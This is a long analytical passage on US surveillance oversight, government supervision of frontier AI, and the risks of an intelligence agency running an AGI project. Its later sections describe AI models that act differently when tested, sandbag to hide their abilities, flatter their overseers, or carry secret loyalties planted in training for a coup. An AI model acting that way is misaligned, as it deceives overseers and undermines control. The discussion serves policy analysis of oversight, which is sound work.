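The intervals became much shorter, which is encouraging, though only for secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that have not.

Permanent oversight bodies uncovered none of these cases, although the intelligence committees and inspectors general existed for only the last two. Reporters, leakers and temporary commissions made most of the discoveries. The permanent bodies were more useful afterwards, because they could legally demand documents and had staff who could spend years reading them. Hardly anyone went to prison; Rodriguez, for example, retired and published a memoir.

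Congress restricted the NSA after SHAMROCK, but after Stellarwind it legalised much of what the agency had been doing and added court supervision. Supporters can fairly say that this is how a democracy should settle such questions, since Congress debated the law in public and voted on it. But the agencies also learned from this that a useful programme can continue after it is exposed.

### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

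In January 2025 President Trump's staff told the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign, then fired them. That left one member, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three for a quorum. Two of the fired members sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the firings were illegal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. An appeals court suspended his order in July because the law that created the board does not clearly limit the president's power to remove its members.

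The judges then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the court held 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president to firing the commissioners "for cause" (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). In November, James still argued for the board's independence (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026), but the board's former members now look unlikely to win.

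The board's staff still publishes reports. One, issued in the spring of 2026, praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be searching the collected data for Americans too rarely. Nextgov quotes a critic who called it "a BethCLOB report". The staff can still be critical, and PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists a report that found an FBI process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacking in rigour. But the board in its old form, whose members could read the classified files, did much to expose misuse of Section 702. The FBI has admitted improperly searching the data for people connected with the Capitol riot of January 2021 and for people arrested in the racial justice protests of 2020.

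Trump also fired 17 inspectors general within days of taking office in January 2025. They included those at the departments of Defense and State and, according to The Washington Times (2025), the Department of Energy, which makes the country's nuclear warheads. The Inspector General Act required him to notify Congress and give reasons first. Judge Ana Reyes wrote that September that it was "obvious" Trump had violated the act, but she did not reinstate the inspectors (CBS News). *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the administration had fired nearly 20 inspectors general and held up funding for their joint council.

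Congress extended Section 702 twice for a few weeks in the spring of 2026, then let it lapse on 12 June. Collection continues because the surveillance court had approved a year of it in March, and the law allows existing orders to run until they expire. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). FBI searches for Americans in the data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

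The main dispute in Congress is whether the FBI should need a warrant for those searches. The surveillance court thinks it should not, but Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a 2019 federal appeals court opinion and a district judge in December 2024 gave support to the view that it should.

The court's March ruling is still secret, although the deadline for releasing it passed on 13 September. A senator says the judges "found major compliance problems" (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The privacy group EPIC sued for the ruling's release on 24 November, but Congress may vote on renewal before the public sees it.

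Supporters of Section 702 hope to renew it before the new Congress meets in January, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants it renewed now because he expects the next Congress to insist on "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Democrats had largely abandoned the law in the spring, after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had been a mortgage official, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. Their trust in the agencies evidently depended on who ran them, which the law does not determine.

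If Congress does nothing, collection under the March ruling has to stop on 17 March 2027. The agencies would then generally need a separate court order for each target, which is hardly practical for hundreds of thousands of targets. In June Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who help oversee the agencies as chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Bush had also relied on his own authority in 2001, but in secret.

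## How far security agencies already run or supervise frontier AI

Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which ran the SHAMROCK and Stellarwind surveillance programmes, has had the power to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. As far as outsiders know, no US security agency builds *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time, which come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the agencies seem to have more influence over these companies than the published rules suggest, and the Pentagon has cut off one company that refused its terms.

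### Proposals for a state project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, reportedly for leaking, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI companies and the government would form a joint venture, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He does not necessarily expect the army to take over the laboratories.

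Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and he thinks a private company probably cannot keep out China's spies without the intelligence agencies. The agencies would vet the researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. He also argues that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world, and that the United States has long experience of keeping its military under elected control. He admits he is not confident a government project would be competent. In a footnote, he suggests the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project.

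That long experience is reassuring about the regular armed forces but less so about the NSA, which hid SHAMROCK for thirty years. Aschenbrenner's security measures would put the intelligence agencies inside the project.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" as the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to fund the program and the Pentagon to help give it priority. Congress has not set up the program. On the day the commission published its report, a journalist argued in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Axios (2025) found wide support in both parties for beating China but little wish to regulate AI companies.

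The most detailed proposal is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI. They spent a year studying how the government could build *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people at every task. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and staff of the leading AI companies.

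Harris and Harris concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, with support from the NSA, the CIA and the military's cyber and research agencies. That department succeeded the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so this would resemble the American arrangement of 1946 more than the wartime one. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving work day to day. Harris and Harris therefore want companies to build the system under government supervision, with close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The specialists' doubts are fairly strong evidence, because many of the specialists came from institutions that would gain power from a state project.

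But putting a civilian department in charge would not keep the security services out. The security specialists told Harris and Harris that defences alone could not protect a project, and that it would need a counter-intelligence team attacking rival projects from the start. Harris and Harris also worry about the few people who would control what the project builds. They want overseers to talk directly to researchers, because some companies use their policy staff to filter what the government hears, and they want legal protection for whistleblowers. They also ask how many people should have to approve a major decision.

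Readers cannot check much of the evidence. Harris and Harris write that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, but they rely heavily on anonymous interviews and have blacked out some passages.

### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic developed a model called Claude Mythos that could find thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the company delayed the model's release and let about 150 organisations use a preview to repair their systems.

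On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create two things.

One is a classified benchmark, a secret process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director consults other officials and then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do the following:

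1. Ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. Help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Another clause bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Trump had rejected an earlier draft, which had a 90-day period, hours before he was due to sign it. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks said companies could comply with the shorter period without delaying their releases.

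The framework is not fully voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company that declines to hand over its model can still be given the label, which depends on a test the company can neither see nor contest. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini note in WSGR Data Advisor that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets no deadline for the government's answer. Developers learn their results only "as appropriate".

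The label could also have consequences outside the framework. The lawyers consider a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, which would limit who abroad could use it. They add that the president can still demand information from companies, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act. A developer that turns down the testing programme could therefore still face export controls or demands for information.

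Mingyan (Iris) Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch an error. She wants federally funded research centres to assess the tests, and a civilian standards agency to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would be an improvement, but the centres already work for the agencies whose tests they would check, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of the AI companies.

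There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them and hackers could learn from them. That doesn't explain why the government has to hide the programme's rules.

### The secret framework in practice

On 3 August the White House said that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said the agencies had met their deadline (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A few weeks before the announcement, AI agents had broken into real companies.

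The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government gave it 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Even companies that want early access as trusted partners have struggled to understand the programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

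On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not name any companies. Access could mean using a model through the company's own service, installing a copy on government computers, or testing a model before release, and each would give the NSA a very different amount of power. The White House had meanwhile told developers that it would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can recall after release.

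*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, suggests that supervision goes much further than the order. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

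VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and largely approves of it. He does not identify his sources, the models or the legal basis for rejecting them. Public statements do support part of his account. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

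If VandeHei is right, the government has something close to the preclearance that its own order disclaims. The companies may have agreed to every request, which would make the arrangement formally voluntary. But they sell to the government and need its goodwill on exports, so a request from the NSA is hard to refuse.

The NSA has a conflict of interest over encryption. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a new way to break encryption is more useful to the agency if few others know about it. The NSA could have wanted a pause to give Americans time to protect themselves, or to keep the method to itself. Its public warning in early December, with guidance on moving to stronger encryption, is evidence that protection was at least part of the motive.

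### The civilian testing centre

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), could have balanced the NSA as a civilian body. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

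An Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirms that publication stopped but does not confirm who ordered the halt. It puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director.

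Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a similar account from The Information, which said that three senior officials would move to the White House and that two presidential appointees had been co-managing the centre since about April. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention, but it would also bring the main civilian tester closer to the president, to whom the NSA director already answers. Without the centre's reports, outsiders have no official American test results to compare with the companies' own claims.

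### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses including warfare, intelligence and logistics. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing. The contracts provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other and to cooperate much more closely than in an ordinary software sale.

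The contracts are still small for the industry, at most $800 million in total. Harris and Harris cite an expectation that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Groves and Beria paid for nearly everything in their projects and could decide what to build. The Pentagon pays for a tiny part of frontier AI, so it has to influence companies in other ways.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes the court's opinion, describes Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's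 chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products endanger its systems. Three days later his chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

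On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk in the department's systems, whether the department or its contractors used it. The judges also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger. A court in California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law.

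On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that he skipped the notice the law requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely in late November because the full court has overturned similar rulings before.

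The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not wanting a supplier to decide which lawful operations its software may support, but it could have bought from someone else. The designation also required the Pentagon's contractors to stop using Claude in Pentagon systems, and it showed other AI companies what might happen to them if they refused. It did not give the Pentagon control of Anthropic, which kept its terms and went on developing models.

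The government has not treated Claude as simply dangerous, either. The NSA, which is part of the same department, received exemptions and has been experimenting with Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked this to the designation, but Defense One later attributed it to a separate dispute over export controls, which the administration has since settled.

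### Party control in China

China's leaders openly use the "two bombs, one satellite" programme as a model. They call today's version the "new whole-nation system", in which the party picks a few vital technologies and makes ministries, companies and research institutes work together on them. In March 2023 the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which ranks above the science ministry, to direct this work. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the party's seven top leaders, heads it. Like Zhou Enlai's Central Special Committee, it relies on party rank rather than the police. Its deliberations are secret, so it is hard to tell how many decisions it makes.

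The party's control is most visible in chipmaking. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and export controls prevent China from buying them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, though it had not yet made working chips. Some recruits worked under false names, and managers kept the teams isolated from each other. Huawei, the electronics company, coordinated the wider effort under a strategy that Ding oversees. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the secrecy it describes resembles that of Factory 221, the old bomb plant in Qinghai.

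Companies build China's AI models. Harris and Harris cite reports from 2025 that DeepSeek, one of the best known, made some employees hand in their passports because they knew possible state secrets. Local officials told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and investors had to go through the party committee of Zhejiang province to approach the company. These measures control people and money, but they are not evidence that officials choose the research. DeepSeek has also published the weights of its main models, which no weapons programme would do. There is no good public evidence that China's army or its intelligence ministry runs a leading AI laboratory, though a secret one could exist.

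### Supervising, buying or running

An agency *supervises* AI development when it tests or restricts what others build. It *buys* AI when it pays for access or for custom products. It *runs* development when it decides what to build, directs the people who build it, and controls the result.

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | NSA director | Supervising |
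| Reported pauses and rejected models | NSA and White House | Supervising, close to licensing |
| Civilian testing centre | Commerce Department, increasingly the White House | Supervising |
| Pentagon contracts of 2025 | Pentagon and the companies | Buying |
| NSA's use of Mythos | Anthropic and the NSA | Buying |
| Supply-chain designation | Secretary of War | Buying, used as pressure |
| DeepSeek | Company, under party and local officials | Supervising |
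| Chinese chip machine | Party commission, through Huawei | Running |
| Aschenbrenner's proposed project | Government, through a joint venture | Running |
| Harris and Harris's proposed project | Energy Department | Supervising |

Only one existing project in the table is state-run. It makes equipment for chip factories, and a party commission directs it, not a security service. On the public evidence, no security service runs frontier AI development.

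The reported pauses are the hardest to classify. An agency that can stop a line of research decides part of what gets built, even if it employs none of the researchers. A pause also works only if the agency can check that the company has obeyed, so the NSA would need more access to the laboratories than it needs to test a model before release.

The order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property but does not specify whether the NSA receives copies of the models or only uses them on the companies' computers. This matters because if the agency holds a copy of the weights, it has custody of the model and no longer depends on the company's permission to use it.

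## Which lessons carry over to an AGI project run by an intelligence agency

If Washington set up its own AGI project, the NSA would be an obvious agency to run it. It already evaluates AI companies' models and employs some of the government's best hackers. Supporters would have four good arguments: the agency could protect the model from foreign spies, has legal powers that companies lack, has long experience with secrets, and answers to an elected president.

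### The case for an intelligence agency

The risk that the model's weights will be stolen is the strongest argument for putting an intelligence agency in charge. Specialists rate AI developers' defences on a five-level scale that RAND, an American think tank, published in 2024. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates or disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a developer that has become a foreign state's top target. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3. Companies do not publish their levels, and her guess may be out of date. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, describes the attackers at level 5 as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

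*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that a company may need government help to stop attacks by a determined state. The NSA knows what such attacks look like because it carries them out itself.

The government can also do things that no company can, such as tapping a suspected spy's phone or arresting him. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the supply of materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the president might be able to use the act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how much the act allows.

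Intelligence agencies have experience moving secrets quickly. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for urgent warnings that the NSA later operated. In its first year, the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for warnings about dangerous AI.

Aschenbrenner's argument about accountability in Situational Awareness is that the head of a company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, and that the special boards meant to restrain AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". A president can dismiss an agency head overnight but has no such power over a chief executive.

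The risk of theft is a reason for an agency to guard the project, but not for it to decide what to build or how to use the result. RAND has studied how the government and the developers could improve security together, without state ownership. China's missile force also separates guarding warheads from using them, since the soldiers who look after the warheads have no missiles. Accountability is a weak reason to choose the NSA, because the Energy Department answers to the same president and Congress can follow its work more easily.

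### Staff who can refuse

The bomb projects needed huge numbers of people, but few refused to take part. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds, according to Common Dreams. Refusal has mattered more when leaders needed people to use force or break the law. In 1953 Khrushchev needed army officers to arrest Beria, and one marshal refused. In 2004 President Bush changed the NSA's warrantless surveillance only when senior officials were ready to resign.

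Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse illegal orders as one of the checks that make government control safe. AGI could do much of the work of those generals and their staffs, and it would refuse such orders only if its developers had trained it to.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let someone seize a state without the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, which has been necessary so far. A leader could replace those people with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone who controls training could also give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it behaves normally for everyone until it acts for that person. If the model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group could have *exclusive access* to abilities such as hacking, weapons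 design or strategic planning, which the rest of the government lacks and may not know about.

Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and the argument applies as much to a chief executive or a president as to a spy chief. But an intelligence agency's usual practices would make both secret loyalties and exclusive access more likely. Under compartmentalisation, few people would see enough of the training to notice a secret loyalty. Kurchatov's colleagues worked with him for years without knowing that some of his ideas came from stolen papers. Classification is also meant to give only a few people access.

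Vetting and access logs would help against a lone employee who tampers with a model, and Aschenbrenner thinks the AI companies have hardly any such controls. These controls would do little against the head of the agency, who could decide who reads the logs.

AI models tend to tell people what they want to hear, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A ruler might therefore get no more honest answers from AI staff than Hussein Kamel got from his engineers, even though a model has no family or career to protect. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to correct a model's bad behaviour can make it worse. A spy chief who punished unwelcome answers during training could end up with a model that flatters him as Kamel's engineers did.

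### Uses at home

AGI would be more useful to an intelligence agency against rivals in its own government than the atomic bomb was to Beria. The agency could use it against other officials at any time, as Beria could use his police files against any of his colleagues.

Analysts could read only a limited number of the telegrams collected under SHAMROCK. Section 702 now covers hundreds of thousands of foreign targets, and analysts probably cannot read most of what those people write, but a capable model could. It could also search the same messages for information about Americans, or try to change people's minds in millions of private conversations.

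National security agencies have started to use AI. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks writes that the Defense Department uses it to find threatening activity, and ultimately possible targets, in thousands of hours of drone footage. She also worries that American and foreign hacking tools could fight each other and start a war without any human deciding to. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) writes that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security monitor social media and use facial recognition on people with constitutional rights.

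This is the best reason not to let an intelligence agency in particular develop AGI. The Energy Department has no daily use for the warheads it makes, but surveillance is the NSA's job. Keeping the NSA out of development would not solve the problem, because it can use a company's model, as it has with Mythos. But someone outside the agency would then know what the model can do and could object, as Anthropic did over surveillance of Americans.

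### Copies and know-how

Guards can discover a stolen warhead by counting the warheads in a store, but counting can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights. Stolen weights would also be more damaging than the warhead design that A. Q. Khan's network sold to Libya, because Libya still had no weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, while a thief would need only computers to run the model. Both differences strengthen the case for professional protection of the weights.

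The usual nuclear safeguards are also harder to apply to an AGI model. China and Pakistan keep their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, but a model is useful only while it is running, so the agency would keep it loaded all the time. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model would also struggle to prove that it was gone, as Saddam Hussein did with his banned weapons. Deleting a file leaves even less evidence than destroying a weapon, and another copy could exist.

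Both methods and model weights can leak. RAND calls algorithmic insights, the know-how that improves AI systems, some of the most valuable strategic assets in the field. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with up-to-date methods could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power. An agency might protect a lead for a year or two, which could matter a great deal if AGI arrives quickly, but it could not keep the technology to itself for long.

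### Companies that own the technology

Groves and Beria had to build most of the industry they needed. Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that in AI the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are already private. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about ten per cent, according to *Foreign Affairs*. An intelligence agency would therefore have to hire the companies or force them to cooperate.

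For now, AI researchers' ability to resign from a project they dislike and work for a competitor is a check on the government. Kapitsa had no such choice after the Soviet authorities kept him from returning to Cambridge. The check would weaken if the government took most of the computing power, or if it limited researchers' freedom to leave, as Aschenbrenner expects.

A single project could stop more easily to deal with a danger, though. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a company that stops may lose its lead to a less careful competitor, and that Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards in that situation. A government project could set one rule for when to stop, and no American competitor could take the lead when it did.

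*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on the dangers of an AGI race. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry makes both companies and countries cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which rivals cannot tell how far each other has got, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. An intelligence agency might speed up the race, but it would be unlikely to make it more transparent, and a secret project would add to the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

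### Knowing whether it is safe

Beria distrusted his scientists, but at the test in 1949 he could see for himself that the bomb worked. An AI project has no test that clear. A capable model can still be unsafe, and it may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. It may also deliberately do badly so that its overseers underestimate its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

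Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the technical teams to make a *safety case* at each stage, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. She does not think anyone could yet make a full safety case for AI much more advanced than that of 2025, so she concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

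A successful nuclear test showed only that the bomb worked, so the Soviet bomb project could succeed on its own terms while hiding what its plutonium plant had poured into the Techa river. An AGI project could not succeed while hiding that kind of harm, because a model that its makers do not control is a failure even for them. It therefore needs people with no stake in the result to look for faults. If the NSA built a model, the agency's director might also judge it, since Executive Order 14409 already lets him decide which models count as dangerously capable at hacking.

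### Deeks's double black box

Deeks calls AI inside national security agencies a *double black box* because outsiders cannot see how the agencies make decisions, and even the people who use an AI system often cannot see how it reached its answer.

*Losing public law values*, a book excerpt published by the Miller Center, explains how the use of AI models makes oversight harder. Government lawyers normally ask officials what they plan to do and why, but they cannot easily find out which factors a model weighed, or whether its training data included messages the government collected without a required warrant. Some power therefore moves to the engineers, who choose what the system should prioritise and may know little law.

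Errors are also harder to trace. After a drone strike that kills civilians, secrecy can hide whether the CIA or the Pentagon was responsible. If an AI system helped choose the target, the fault could also lie with the data, the contractor or the officer who trusted the result. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". A similar problem arose without modern AI when the intelligence director's office misunderstood the NSA's surveillance tools and misdescribed them to the surveillance court.

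She also thinks AI makes leaks and disagreements between agencies weaker checks on the executive. That fits the American record, in which reporters and leakers exposed more than the permanent oversight bodies did. Edward Snowden and the officials who threatened to resign in 2004 could not have acted as they did if machines had held their jobs.

Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI, often from contractors. An agency that built its own model would know what data the model was trained on, so its lawyers could check more than they can with a contractor's product. But Congress and the courts would no longer have a company to question.

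American courts and newspapers still make an important difference, because no Soviet reporter could have exposed Laboratory B and no Chinese court could have heard a case about Factory 221. But these checks are slow. The American scandals since 1945 took at least two years to become widely known, and Aschenbrenner expects a period of about a year in which the situation changes every week. If he is roughly right, a newspaper could report an abuse of AGI too late to stop it.

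### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Gibbons argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons misleads AI policymakers. A nuclear weapon kills when a president orders its use. She says it has no equivalent of releasing an AI model to the public, which can let strangers use the model long afterward to attack infrastructure or design a biological weapon.

She does find the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person too much responsibility. American presidents can order a nuclear launch alone, most Americans are uncomfortable with that, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. She sees a similar danger in the heads of AI companies, who decide on their own to release models that could harm millions of people. But if the government took over those companies, that power would pass to the president, and Aschenbrenner's "sane chain of command" would end with one person, as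 it does for nuclear weapons.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) object to developing AGI in secret. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that AGI would be a general-purpose technology, and that a country gains most from such a technology by spreading it through its economy. They think a secret military project would concentrate power. It would also lose the public's trust, as they think nuclear power did, partly because people linked it with the bomb. They also expect attempts to keep the knowledge secret to fail.

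Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo programme as a model. It was public and civilian, and cost about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project, around 0.4 per cent a year. Apollo is a good example of who should run a large programme, but it does not settle how open the programme can be. NASA could publish a great deal without giving the Soviet Union a Moon rocket, whereas publishing an AI model's weights gives everyone the model. Chessen and Martell accept that the most expensive AI models will need protection from theft, which an Apollo-style agency would probably still have to get from the intelligence services.

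Other critics focus mainly on international control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspectors can see nuclear plants but can hardly tell military AI from civilian AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also rejects the parallel. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than an international agreement. These criticisms barely weaken the lessons about management. An official who handled model weights without an auditor, for example, would have the same opportunity that A. Q. Khan had.

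### Safeguards, and what secrecy does to them

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for an AGI project under direct US government control, without taking a position on whether the project should exist. Several of them would have addressed failures in the weapons programmes:

| Safeguard | A failure it might have prevented | Does it survive secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Nobody checked A. Q. Khan's spending | Only if the agency cannot exclude the auditors |
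| Separate risk monitoring | In 1966 the men who vouched for China's missile test were building the missile and the warhead | Yes, if the monitors can see every part of the project |
| Protected dissent | Obeidi was afraid to give Kamel an honest estimate | Inside the project, but not in public |
| Divided custody | Beria ran the spies, the laboratories and the plants | Yes |
| Planned succession | In 1953 Stalin's heirs had to search Beria's safes | Only if the successors know about the project |

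**Outside audit** is the safeguard that secrecy damages most. American agencies have inspectors general who can demand records, and the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that such offices know enough about AI, so she suggests a special inspector general, like the one for Afghanistan's reconstruction. But the White House hid the legal justification for Stellarwind from the NSA's inspector general, and President Trump has since fired many inspectors general. The law would have to bar the agency from refusing the new inspector access, and even then a president might remove the inspector.

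Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk AI in national security by statute, as it does covert action, and to create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Patel sees a practical problem with this, because covert operations are separate events an agency can report one at a time, while an AI system may run all day. Congress would have to specify which decisions it wants to hear about. She also notes that the government has released redacted surveillance court rulings about programmes it had long hidden, which suggests it could disclose more about AI than it usually claims.

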